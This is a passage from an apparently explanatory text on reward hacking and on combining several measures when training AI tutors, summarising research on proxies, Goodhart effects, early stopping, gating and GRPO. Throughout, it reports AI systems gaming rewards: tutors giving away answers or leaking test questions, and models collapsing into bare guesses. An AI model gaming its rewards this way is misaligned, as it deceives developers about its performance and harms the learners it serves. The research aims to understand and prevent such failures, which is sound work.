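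So leaving something out of the proxy is sometimes harmless, but it can become harmful when the robot has more policies to choose from. Suppose the robot can also randomise which rooms it cleans. One policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for an average proxy score of 0.9 and an average true value of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score but nearly halves the true value.

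Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The same is true when only policies close to the highest proxy score are considered.

The result changes when there is a finite list of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, then for any true objective there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the objective does. When the maker of the fractions tutor trains it, training adjusts the probabilities of the tutor's messages by tiny amounts, so an incomplete proxy will be hackable. When the maker chooses among five finished versions, an incomplete proxy can be safe. But the theorem only proves that such a proxy exists, and the maker would have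 to know the true ranking to be sure of having found it.

A hackable measure also won't necessarily be hacked, because the definition counts every pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues think the definition may be too strict for this reason, and note that careful developers had usually avoided reward hacking before the paper was written. The proof rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how often a real tutor would go wrong.

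### Why a proxy helps before it harms

In the sixty-minute example, the lesson improved at first because each extra minute of an activity is worth less than the one before. Karwowski and colleagues found an explanation for the same pattern that works even if every minute is worth the same.

Take a lesson with just two activities. A minute of hinted practice is really worth 1 point and a minute of unaided problems 2, but the proxy has these values the wrong way round. At first, the tutor spends 15 minutes on each activity and wastes the other 30 on chatter. Both activities raise the proxy, so training increases both at the expense of the chatter, with hinted practice growing twice as fast. Once the hour is full, the only way to raise the proxy further is to replace unaided problems with hinted practice:

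| Stage | Hinted practice | Unaided problems | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 min | 15 min | 45 | 45 |
| Lesson full | 35 min | 25 min | 95 | 85 |
| End of training | 60 min | 0 min | 120 | 60 |

Karwowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. A system's possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each objective is a direction through it. If the proxy and the true objective are less than 90 degrees apart, both rise while training moves through the interior. When training reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true objective. In the example, the face is the sixty-minute limit, and the two objectives are about 37 degrees apart.

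A smaller angle makes a drop less likely. If the proxy gave even slightly more weight to unaided problems than to hinted practice, the tutor would shift towards unaided problems once the hour was full, and the true value would keep rising. This helps explain why the true value dropped in only some of the simulations. Results from early training can also mislead the maker, because nearly any sensible proxy will look good while the tutor still has waste to remove.

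### Rare, large errors

A measure can also fail because it is sometimes badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measured score M as the true value G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

The true quality of the highest-scoring candidates depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

When both the true value and the error in a score follow a normal distribution, enormous errors are extremely rare, so choosing higher scores keeps finding better candidates, although the score becomes a weaker guide among the very best. When the error follows a power law, huge errors are uncommon but not negligible. If the true value also has an upper limit, stricter selection raises the average true value of the chosen candidates for a while, but later lowers it until they are no better than a random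 pick, because their extreme scores come almost entirely from error.

Suppose that one in a thousand versions of an AI tutor leaks the test questions to pupils, and that leaking raises scores more than good teaching can. If the developer compares five versions and picks the one with the highest scores, the chance of picking one that leaks is about 0.5 per cent. If an automated search compares 5,000 versions, the chance is over 99 per cent. Anyone who had checked the test on only a few versions would probably have found it reliable.

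A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half of the candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. However, the highest scores are an excellent guide if a few candidates are truly exceptional and large errors are rarer than large successes.

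Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is doubtful in teaching. A tutor that gives away answers inflates the practice score while reducing learning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm from selecting on the measure can grow without limit when errors are largest for the worst candidates.

They also simulated a simple recommender system that changes its user's preferences. The measure underestimated how much those preferences would shift, yet its correlation with the goal was 0.8. They drew 100,000 versions of the system and picked the one that scored highest on the measure. It scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, whereas another version would have scored 56,539 on the goal. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling, since its user is little more than one formula. But tutors also change their users, so a test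 on pupils who have never used a tutor may not predict how well it works for pupils who have come to depend on it.

### What changes as systems become more capable

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers how the danger grows with an AI system's abilities. An objective is consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the system brought them about. All seven of the fractions tutor's outcomes are scored this way. The alternative is to score the system's actions, for instance by training a tutor to write what a good teacher would write.

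One paper argues that if a system is capable enough, pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective tends to end in catastrophe. Under the conditions of its model, a designer could prevent this only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Adding measures supplies more of this information, but it may still be far too little.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would do everything it could to achieve it, perhaps changing the world beyond recognition. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. The danger therefore comes from competence, so the same flawed objective can be harmless in a weak system.

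This goes further than the omitted-features model, where the result depends on what the objective leaves out and how far the agent pursues that objective, but it also assumes more. The system is assumed to know its environment and find the best possible strategy for its objective, and the intended setting is a world where nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless. A tutor that can only choose exercises and send messages has little opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests.

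An objective that worked with one language model may fail with a more capable successor, so the tutor's maker should repeat its checks whenever it changes the model, even if the objective stays the same. Scoring the tutor's actions would avoid some of the danger, but a tutor that copies good teachers is unlikely to discover a way of teaching fractions that they don't know.

### Stopping early

All these results concern strong optimisation, so optimising less might avoid the problem. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the right limit on a system's capabilities both prevents catastrophe and produces something valuable. However, it is difficult to know where to set that limit.

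Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training. The trainer first estimates θ, the largest angle by which the proxy and the true objective might differ. Training stops when the proxy's rise per unit of change in the system's behaviour falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate.

In the lesson with two activities, the proxy rises by about 2.24 per unit of change until the hour is full, and by about 0.71 afterwards. With θ at 37 degrees, the threshold is about 1.34, so the rule stops training when the hour is full, just before the true value starts to fall from 85. Stopping early prevents the harm but doesn't find the best lesson, since sixty minutes of unaided problems would have been worth 120.

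The rule prevented every drop in the researchers' simulations, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of environment. It also needs a reliable value for the angle θ, because underestimating it can be as bad as not stopping at all. The researchers suggest estimating θ with a slower and more expensive evaluation of the true objective, such as expert judgement. For the fractions tutor, the maker would have to give delayed tests to pupils who had used different versions, including some it did not plan to release.

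### Staying near known behaviour

Another reply is to keep the system close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that fits this idea. The definition starts with a reference policy, such as the tutor a school already uses, and a proxy that correlates with the true objective under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if maximising the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. This test is more practical than unhackability because the maker can compare the new tutor with the old one in a randomised trial.

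The correlation is evidence only about behaviour like the reference policy's. If the old tutor never gave away answers, its records can't show whether practice scores would still indicate learning with a tutor that did. The maker can limit how far training moves the new tutor from the old one, but this requires the old tutor to be good. The limit also keeps many of the old tutor's faults and rules out large improvements as well as large failures.

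The maker could instead let the tutor's behaviour change while protecting the omitted outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent keeps every omitted feature constant, a suitable proxy matches the true value exactly, so raising the proxy also raises the true value. In the three-activity lesson that starts with 4, 28 and 28 minutes, the maker could keep new contexts at 28 minutes and optimise the other two activities. Each would then get 16 minutes, and the true value would rise from 12.6 to 13.3.

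A time limit is easy to enforce, but what matters is how much pupils learn in those 28 minutes. A tutor under pressure to raise the other outcomes might fill the time with easy problems that leave pupils fresh for the practice that counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of features.

### Revising the objective

The maker can also change the objective as results arrive. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then either gives the agent a new objective or switches it off. If the agent is the worst possible kind, one that ruins an omitted feature for a tiny gain elsewhere, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

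They get a better result by assuming that the agent is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted feature only to gain on a rewarded one. The person should then reward whichever features would add the most value for the resources used. If the sixty-minute lesson starts with 4 minutes of hinted practice and 28 minutes of each other activity, a fifth minute of hinted practice adds about 0.24 to the lesson's value, while a 29th minute of either other activity adds about 0.09. Rewarding hinted practice is right at that stage, although it would eventually ruin the lesson if the maker never changed the objective.

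The agent must also change things slowly enough for the person to notice and respond. Each revision is then safe until the features are too evenly balanced for an incomplete objective to guarantee further improvement. In the model, reaching the best possible state requires both revision and protection. At each step, the agent trades only between the features that are most and least valuable at the margin and leaves the others unchanged.

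*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a related guarantee that, under its assumptions, a policy maximising the repaired reward function does at least as well on the true objective as the reference policy.

In all of these versions, the maker needs information about the outcomes that the current objective omits. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees the whole state of the world at every revision. But the fractions tutor's maker learns only after twelve weeks whether pupils still understand fractions. If it retrains the tutor every Friday, it will have done so about a dozen times before the first result arrives. It would have to make much smaller changes, or find earlier measures that predict the twelve-week results.

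## Ways to combine several measures

Even if the maker of the fractions tutor could measure every outcome as soon as a lesson ended, it would still have to decide how much of one outcome to give up for another. Suppose it has finished four versions of the tutor and scored each from 0 to 1:

| Tutor | Comprehension | Motivation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
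| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The maker can discard tutor C because B beats it on every outcome. Economists say that B Pareto-dominates C. None of A, B and D dominates another, so the choice among them depends on the aggregation rule.

### Five rules

In the formulas below, c, m and t stand for a tutor's scores on comprehension, motivation and transfer. A weighted sum combines them in the same way as Twitter's ranking formula:

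score = w₁c + w₂m + w₃t

The weights fix the rate at which a gain in one outcome pays for a loss in another. The worst-dimension rule allows no such payment, because it scores a tutor by its weakest outcome:

score = min(c, m, t)

A threshold rule rejects any tutor that falls below a minimum τ on some outcome:

accept only if c ≥ τ₁, m ≥ τ₂ and t ≥ τ₃

The maker then needs another rule to choose among the tutors that pass. A guardrail metric is a measure that nobody tries to maximise, but the maker can reject a change that misses its threshold.

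Strict priority, or lexicographic order, ranks tutors the way a dictionary ranks words. If transfer comes first and comprehension second, tutor X beats tutor Y when

t(X) > t(Y), or t(X) = t(Y) and c(X) > c(Y)

and motivation breaks any remaining tie. Finally, gating gives credit for some outcomes only when a more important one is good enough. With transfer as the important one:

score = t + c + m if t ≥ τ, and score = t otherwise

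A tutor that fails a threshold is rejected, while one that fails a gate is still considered but gets a low score. This matters in training because early versions may fail everything and still have to learn from small improvements.

| Rule | A | B | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 | A |
| Worst dimension | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | B |
| Motivation of at least 0.4, then highest transfer | 0.2 | 0.6 | Rejected | B |
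| Strict priority for transfer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | D |
| Gate at 0.5 on transfer | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | B |

### Small changes that alter the choice

The choice of weights affects which tutor wins, even though equal weights sound neutral. Suppose the maker varies the weight on transfer and splits the rest equally between comprehension and motivation. A wins when the transfer weight is below about 0.38, B wins from there up to 0.5, and D wins above 0.5. Raising the transfer weight from a third to 0.4 would give every pupil B instead of A.

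Changing a measure's scale has the same effect as changing its weight. If the maker marked transfer out of 1.5 and the other two outcomes out of 1, the three transfer scores would be 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2. B would then have the highest unweighted total, with 2.1 against 2.0 for both A and D, even though what the pupils learned had not changed.

The worst-dimension rule also depends on how the measures are scaled, because it compares a motivation score with a transfer score. Under this rule, improving any outcome but the weakest doesn't raise the overall score, so a tutor with scores of 1, 1 and 0.6 would only tie with B.

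Under strict priority for transfer, a tutor with 0.81 on transfer and zero on everything else would beat D. Exact ties between measured scores are also rare, so comprehension and motivation would hardly ever count. The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can send the maker round in circles. Take three more tutors:

| Tutor | Transfer | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 0.5 |
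| F | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| G | 0.72 | 0.7 |

If transfer scores within 0.05 of each other count as ties and comprehension breaks the ties, F beats E and G beats F on comprehension, but E beats G on transfer. The ranking is then circular. Rounding all the transfer scores to the nearest tenth before comparing them prevents this, but it arbitrarily separates close scores such as 0.74 and 0.76.

### A balanced option that no weights select

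A weighted sum can exclude some balanced systems whatever the weights. Suppose three tutors score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on comprehension and motivation. If comprehension has weight w and motivation has weight 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced tutor never has the highest total, even though neither of the others does at least as well on both measures. The worst-dimension rule would choose the balanced tutor because its lowest score is 0.4, while the others each have a lowest score of 0.

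On a graph, the balanced tutor lies below the straight line that joins the other two. A weighted sum never selects an option below such a line, whatever the value of w. A balanced tutor with (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the line and win with any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A supporter of weighted sums could reply that the maker should give half the pupils one extreme tutor and half the other. The average would be (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than (0.4, 0.4) on both outcomes. But half the pupils would understand fractions and hate them, while the rest would enjoy fractions without understanding them. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the maker cares about the average or about each pupil.

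### The dispute over scalar reward

This limitation is part of a broader disagreement about whether one number can express everything an AI system should pursue. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximising a scalar reward could produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. The game-playing program AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win, and from this learned openings, tactics and when to play safe.

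Silver and colleagues expected many different rewards to lead to similar abilities. This gives the tutor's maker a reason to be careful, because a tutor that can explain fractions well may also be good at persuading users to rate it highly, and the reward determines which ability it uses. They also distinguished their hypothesis from an older one, that rewards can represent all goals. The maker relies on the older hypothesis, because the maker's problem is to state the right goal.

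*Scalar reward is not enough* argues that weighted sums miss options like the balanced tutor, and that no scalar can represent strict priority. It also cites animals, which have separate signals for hunger, thirst and pain. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours, so the paper argues that a single signal is unlikely to work for both.

A scalar need not be a weighted sum, which gives supporters of scalar reward a good answer to the mathematical objection. For example, adding the square roots of the two scores gives the balanced tutor about 1.26 and each extreme tutor 1. A scalar fails to reproduce strict priority only when scores can take any value on a continuous scale. If the scores are whole percentages, 1,000,000t + 1,000c + m ranks tutors exactly as strict priority does. A system must eventually choose one action, so it needs some ranking of its options,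 and one number per option can record any consistent ranking of a finite list. *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts that a system with several rewards still needs a way to decide between them. It also accepts that a system with one reward might develop internal rewards of its own, as evolution gave animals separate drives although it selects only for reproduction.

Rewarding the worst dimension can give different results depending on when the reward is calculated. Suppose a tutor spends the first half of a lesson on comprehension and earns (1, 0), then spends the second half on motivation and earns (0, 1). The whole lesson earns (1, 1), so its worst dimension is 1. But if the developer rewarded the worst dimension after each half, the tutor would get zero both times. To reward the whole lesson correctly, the developer would have to wait until the end, just as AlphaZero was rewarded only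 at the end of each game. The tutor would then have less feedback to learn from.

The better argument for keeping several numbers is practical. A designer who combines all the measures into one number has to settle every trade-off in advance, and the total doesn't show how she settled them. *Scalar reward is not enough* gives the hypothetical example of a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system keeps separate values, it can detect that the trade-off is unfamiliar and shut down or call a person. After an accident, it can also report which trade-off it made, while a system with one number can report only that its action had the highest score.

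The maker of an AI tutor can accept both arguments. When it chooses among finished versions, it has good reason to look at the separate scores. Common training methods for language models use one number per answer, so for training the maker has to decide how to compute that number.

### When the easier reward takes over

Rewards are usually combined by adding them up, but this can fail badly. In experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026), adding a second, reasonable reward often destroyed a model's performance on the main task, even though training still rewarded that task. They call this failure multi-reward hacking, where the way the rewards combine makes the combined reward rise while the true objective falls.

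Their mathematical model has a primary reward and an auxiliary reward, each worth 0 or 1. For the fractions tutor, the primary reward could be a point when the pupil solves a new problem unaided, and the auxiliary reward a point when she gives the exchange a thumbs-up. The system can do nothing useful, pursue the auxiliary reward or pursue the primary one. Two probabilities describe the situation:

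- η is the compatibility of the rewards, meaning the chance that a response earns both.
- ρ is the chance that an attempt at the primary task succeeds when it does not earn both.

Pursuing the auxiliary reward always earns that reward, and earns the primary one as well with probability η. Pursuing the primary reward is less certain, because teaching is harder than pleasing. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, which are values from the paper, the tutor's prospects are as follows:

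| Result | Gives the answer | Asks guiding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and unaided success | 10% | 10% |
| Thumbs-up only | 90% | 0% |
| Unaided success only | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum of rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Pupils who get guiding questions succeed unaided 91 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for pupils who get the answer. Giving the answer still earns the higher total reward, by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), or 0.09. This difference is positive whenever the rewards are not perfectly compatible and the primary task sometimes fails.

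Training amplifies the small advantage. The algorithm, GRPO, reinforces responses to a prompt that earn more than their group's average. Giving the answer earns slightly more on average, so the tutor does it more often, which gives the algorithm more examples of it to reinforce. Li and colleagues prove that in their model the probability of the auxiliary behaviour approaches 1, even if the system starts out strongly favouring the primary one. The proof covers any rule that treats the rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. It uses the average update rather than the random updates of real training, and the shift can be very slow.

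Results may improve before the auxiliary behaviour takes over. In one of the paper's calculations, the system starts out doing nothing useful half the time, so both kinds of useful behaviour can become more common. The true value rises as the primary behaviour increases, then falls as the auxiliary behaviour replaces it, much as in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations.

Whether the takeover counts as a failure depends on what the maker wants. If the maker values unaided success at v and a thumbs-up at u, asking questions is better by the maker's own standard only when ρv is greater than u. A maker that valued the two equally would do better by giving the answer, so it would have no reason to call the takeover a failure.

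### Gating the easier reward

Li and colleagues' remedy is to give credit for the auxiliary reward only when the system also earns the primary one:

R = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

P and A are the primary and auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how much the auxiliary reward adds. With λ at 1, a response earns 0 for a thumbs-up alone, 0.5 for unaided success alone and 1 for both. At this setting, giving the answer earns 0.10 on average and asking questions earns about 0.51. In the same mathematical model, training with this gate always ends with the primary behaviour for any positive λ, as long as the primary task is possible and the two rewards are not perfectly compatible.

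The researchers then trained real language models on hard mathematics problems. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. The auxiliary reward was for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens, the pieces of words that such models write. Their main measure, pass@4, is the chance that at least one of four answers to a problem is correct. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, were:

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
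|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum of both rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Correctness, with a constraint on brevity | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

An answer of nine tokens has room only for a guess. For example, when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, Qwen3-1.7B answered "1" with no working after training on the sum, but found the right answer, 4, in a few lines after training with the gate. On Qwen3-4B, training with the gate lowered pass@4 by about five points compared with training on correctness alone, and made answers 44 per cent shorter.

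The minimum rewards answers that are both correct and short, yet training with it produced far fewer of them than training with the gate did. The original model almost never wrote such an answer, and a correct but long answer earned nothing, so at first the rule would have given the model very little to learn from. Scoring by the worst dimension can therefore be a sensible way to choose among finished tutors but a poor reward for training one.

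The constraint required at least half the answers to be short. Once they were, the reward for brevity faded to zero within about twenty training steps, leaving only the reward for correctness, but the model never recovered. A model that has stopped writing out solutions may no longer produce enough good ones to learn from. Developers who notice such a collapse should return to an earlier version of the model, since removing the reward that caused it may not be enough.

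Other experiments had similar results. In one, the auxiliary reward was for giving a negative number as the final answer, which is right for only about 5 per cent of the problems. Training on the sum reduced Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.041, while the gate kept it at 0.632. With the same rewards, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum did as well as one trained on correctness alone for most of its training, then collapsed, so checking only the first half of the run would not have revealed the problem.

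On Llama, another family of models, the gate's advantage depended on the auxiliary reward and the size of the model. With the reward for negative answers, the gate kept pass@4 at about 0.94 on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, while the sum reduced it to about 0.08. With the brevity reward, the smaller model got 65.7 per cent of problems right with the gate and less than 30 per cent with the sum. The gate helped the larger model much less, as it got 62.7 per cent right with the gate and between 55 and 62 per cent with the sum. Both models reached 76.6 per cent when they trained on correctness alone, so adding the brevity reward lowered their accuracy under either rule.

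### Why small weights often fail

Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight prevents a takeover in some settings but not in others. On Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on a reward for negative answers. A smaller weight delayed the collapse, but at every weight the model ended up giving almost only negative answers. On Qwen3-4B, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse when the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, but not when it was for brevity.

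The cause is a step called standardisation. For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem. None is correct and two are short:

| Weight on brevity | Average reward | Standard deviation | Standardised reward of a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 |
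| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0433 | 1.73 |

The weight on brevity cancels out unless at least one of the eight answers is correct, so on the hardest problems training pushes the model towards brevity at full strength. In the mathematical model, when attempts at the primary task succeed no more than a fifth of the time, even a weight of a thousandth lets the auxiliary behaviour take over. A tutor would face the same danger with the topics its pupils find hardest, where pleasantness could count in full even if its weight were tiny.

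Dropping the division helps in theory. The ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is then safe below ρ, so it has to stay under 0.3 for a task that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. But training without the division still collapsed on Qwen3-4B when the weights were equal.

In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify another fault in standardising the sum of rewards. In a group of two answers where one earns nothing, the other gets a standardised reward of 0.71 whether it satisfies one reward or two, so the model learns nothing extra from satisfying both. Their method standardises each reward separately before adding them, which gives the answer 0.71 for satisfying one and 1.41 for satisfying both.

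They also tested weights on mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems from AIME, a difficult competition. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. When the researchers gave credit for length only to correct answers, the share over the limit rose steadily as the weight fell. With their method, this condition also raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of answers over the limit grew from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. It is therefore sensible to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one before adjusting its weight.

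Separate standardisation improved most of the results in NVIDIA's tests, but a closely related method collapsed in Li and colleagues' experiments, with a pass@4 of 0.217 on Qwen3-4B. The length limits may explain much of the difference. A model can solve a hard problem properly within 4,000 tokens, but a 200-token limit strongly encourages guessing.

### Choosing which reward comes first

A gate needs a primary reward, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. To find it automatically, they propose training the model briefly on each reward alone, measuring how far its behaviour moves from the original model's, and choosing the reward that moves it least. They reason that the original model hardly ever took shortcuts, such as answering every problem with a bare guess, so learning one would change its behaviour a lot. The reward chosen this way was correctness in every setting they tried.

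It could easily pick the wrong main outcome for a tutor. Many general chatbots already answer questions directly, so a reward for pleasing pupils might change such a model less than a reward for teaching them. Li and colleagues warn that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. Choosing a tutor's main outcome is also a judgement about education, so the maker shouldn't leave it to a statistic about the model.

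The larger limitation is that a gate requires one reward to deserve priority over the others. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary rewards, or with none, to future work. Brevity is plainly less important than correctness, but comprehension and motivation are harder to rank. If comprehension were the gate, the tutor would earn nothing for keeping a pupil motivated on a day when she understood little, which may be when motivation matters most. For the fractions tutor, a gate suits secondary qualities such as short messages and a friendly tone, but motivation needs a minimum level or a separate reward.

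### Who sets the priorities

Engineers usually write the formula, but *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that they should not settle the trade-offs alone. They are seldom ethicists or lawyers and may not bear responsibility when the system goes wrong. People also disagree about values and change their minds, so the paper recommends a cycle of review and adjustment. Developers first compute a range of good behaviours, each suited to different priorities. An overseer then selects one, reviews the results and changes the selection if necessary, often without retraining the system.

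For the fractions tutor, each group knows something the others don't:

- Pupils know how much frustration they will put up with before they stop trying. Even at twelve, they should have a say in the priorities.
- Teachers know what a class needs next. A class that starts percentages in March may need secure comprehension more than recipes.
- The company knows which combinations are technically possible. It also profits when pupils enjoy the product and schools renew, so it has an interest in a high weight on motivation.
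- A regulator can protect pupils whom a school or company might neglect. It is better placed to set minimums than weights, because one set of weights would impose the same trade-off on every school.

Most teachers could say which of three tutors they would want for their class, but few could say whether transfer deserves a weight of 0.38 or 0.45. The maker can show them the scores of A, B and D, with examples of what pupils did with each. If a teacher cares equally about comprehension and motivation, picking B implies a weight on transfer between 0.38 and 0.5. The maker can then ask her to choose between two more tutors and check whether the weights predict her choice. If the weights keep failing to predict her choices, she may be using a minimum or a strict priority instead.

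When teachers disagree, averaging their weights can select an option that none of them prefers. A teacher who gives transfer a weight of 0.2 prefers A, and one who gives it 0.6 prefers D, but their average of 0.4 selects B. Here B is both teachers' second choice and a fair compromise, but the maker could also offer two settings and let each school choose.

The maker should write its decision down before it sees the final scores, in enough detail for an outsider with those scores to reach the same choice. For the fractions tutor, the document could contain these entries:

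- Outcomes and scales: comprehension, motivation and transfer, each from 0 to 1, with the test behind each score and its margin of error.
- Rule: reject any tutor below 0.4 on motivation, then choose the one with the highest transfer.
- Reason: the schools want pupils to use fractions outside lessons, but teachers expect pupils below 0.4 to give up within a term.
- People: the teachers, pupils and parents whom the maker consulted, the manager who decided, and what the company stands to gain from each option.
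- Known costs: the rule gives no credit for motivation above 0.4, and it would give up any amount of comprehension for a little more transfer.
- Review: the date of the next review, and the results that would bring it forward.

After scoring, the maker should also report how close the decision was. B wins under this rule, but D would win if its motivation score rose from 0.3 to the minimum of 0.4. A teacher who prefers D can then see that the minimum ruled it out and ask what evidence the maker has for setting it at 0.4.

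## Tutors optimised for several learning outcomes

The maker of the fractions tutor compared versions that were already trained. Since 2025, several research groups have trained tutors to improve more than one outcome at once. Most of them used simulated students, which are models that play the learner, because no school would provide pupils for all the conversations that training takes. One pass through 10,000 problems, with eight conversations about each, takes 80,000 conversations, many of them with a tutor that still teaches badly.

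### One weight between solving and teaching

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor mathematics. Its student was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they left unchanged during training. They chose problems that the student could solve alone between 1 and 60 per cent of the time.

After each conversation, the student answered the problem several times, and the share of right answers was its solve rate, s. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores text against written criteria, then read the conversation several times. It checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. If every verdict was favourable, q was 1, and otherwise q was 0. The reward was

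reward = s − λ(1 − q)

where λ is the penalty for a conversation that the judge rejects.

If the tutor states the answer, the student is right every time but the judge objects, so the reward is 1 − λ. If the tutor asks guiding questions instead, the student might be right 60 per cent of the time with no objection, for a reward of 0.6. Stating the answer therefore gives a higher reward whenever λ is below 0.4.

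The researchers trained a separate tutor at each of six weights and tested them all on 500 new problems. The teaching score in the last column comes from a model that played no part in training:

| Weight λ | Rise in solve rate, in points | Solution given away | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
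| 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. Tutors with low penalties also got round the rule, for example by reducing a problem to "2+3=?" and leaving the student to finish it. A penalty weight of 0.5 removed most of this behaviour but lowered the solve rate by about five points.

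The pattern is irregular at weights above 0.5. The tutor with a weight of 1 did worse on all three measures than the tutors with the next lower and next higher weights, perhaps because training runs vary by chance. A developer therefore can't choose a weight just by deciding how much of one outcome to trade for another, and has to train several tutors and compare their scores on each measure.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a gate, under which every rejected conversation received a reward of −λ regardless of the solve rate. With λ set to 1, the gate cut the share of solutions given away from 18.4 to 5.3 per cent, but it also reduced the rise in solve rate from 24.7 to 12.6 points.

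The table's apparent trade-off between better teaching and learning is doubtful because the student was tested on the same problem it had just discussed, with the whole conversation still in view. If the tutor had stated the answer, the student only had to repeat it. Some of the drop in solve rate as λ rises is therefore due to less copying, but the scores can't show how much.

### Learning gain behind two gates

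*The Assistance Dilemma* changes the test so that copying no longer helps. It trains a tutor called Eduardo with the same model as the student, but after the tutoring, the student gets a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and the software replaces every tutor message with a placeholder. If the two had worked on 1/3 + 1/4, the student might get 2/5 + 1/6. It could still see its own remark that it needs pieces of equal size, but not the tutor's statement that the answer is 7/12.

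The reward starts from a normalised learning gain. The student answers the new problem 16 times before any tutoring and 16 times afterwards. With "before" and "after" as the shares of right answers,

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

whenever the student improves. Suppose it gets 4 of 16 right before the conversation and 10 of 16 afterwards. The shares are 0.25 and 0.625, so the gain is 0.375 / 0.75, or 0.5. The student has made up half of the distance to a perfect score. Going from 12 right answers to 14 also earns 0.5, because it halves the number of mistakes too. This keeps the tutor from neglecting students who already do fairly well. If the student gets worse, the reward is the plain difference, so a fall from 12 to 10 earns −0.125.

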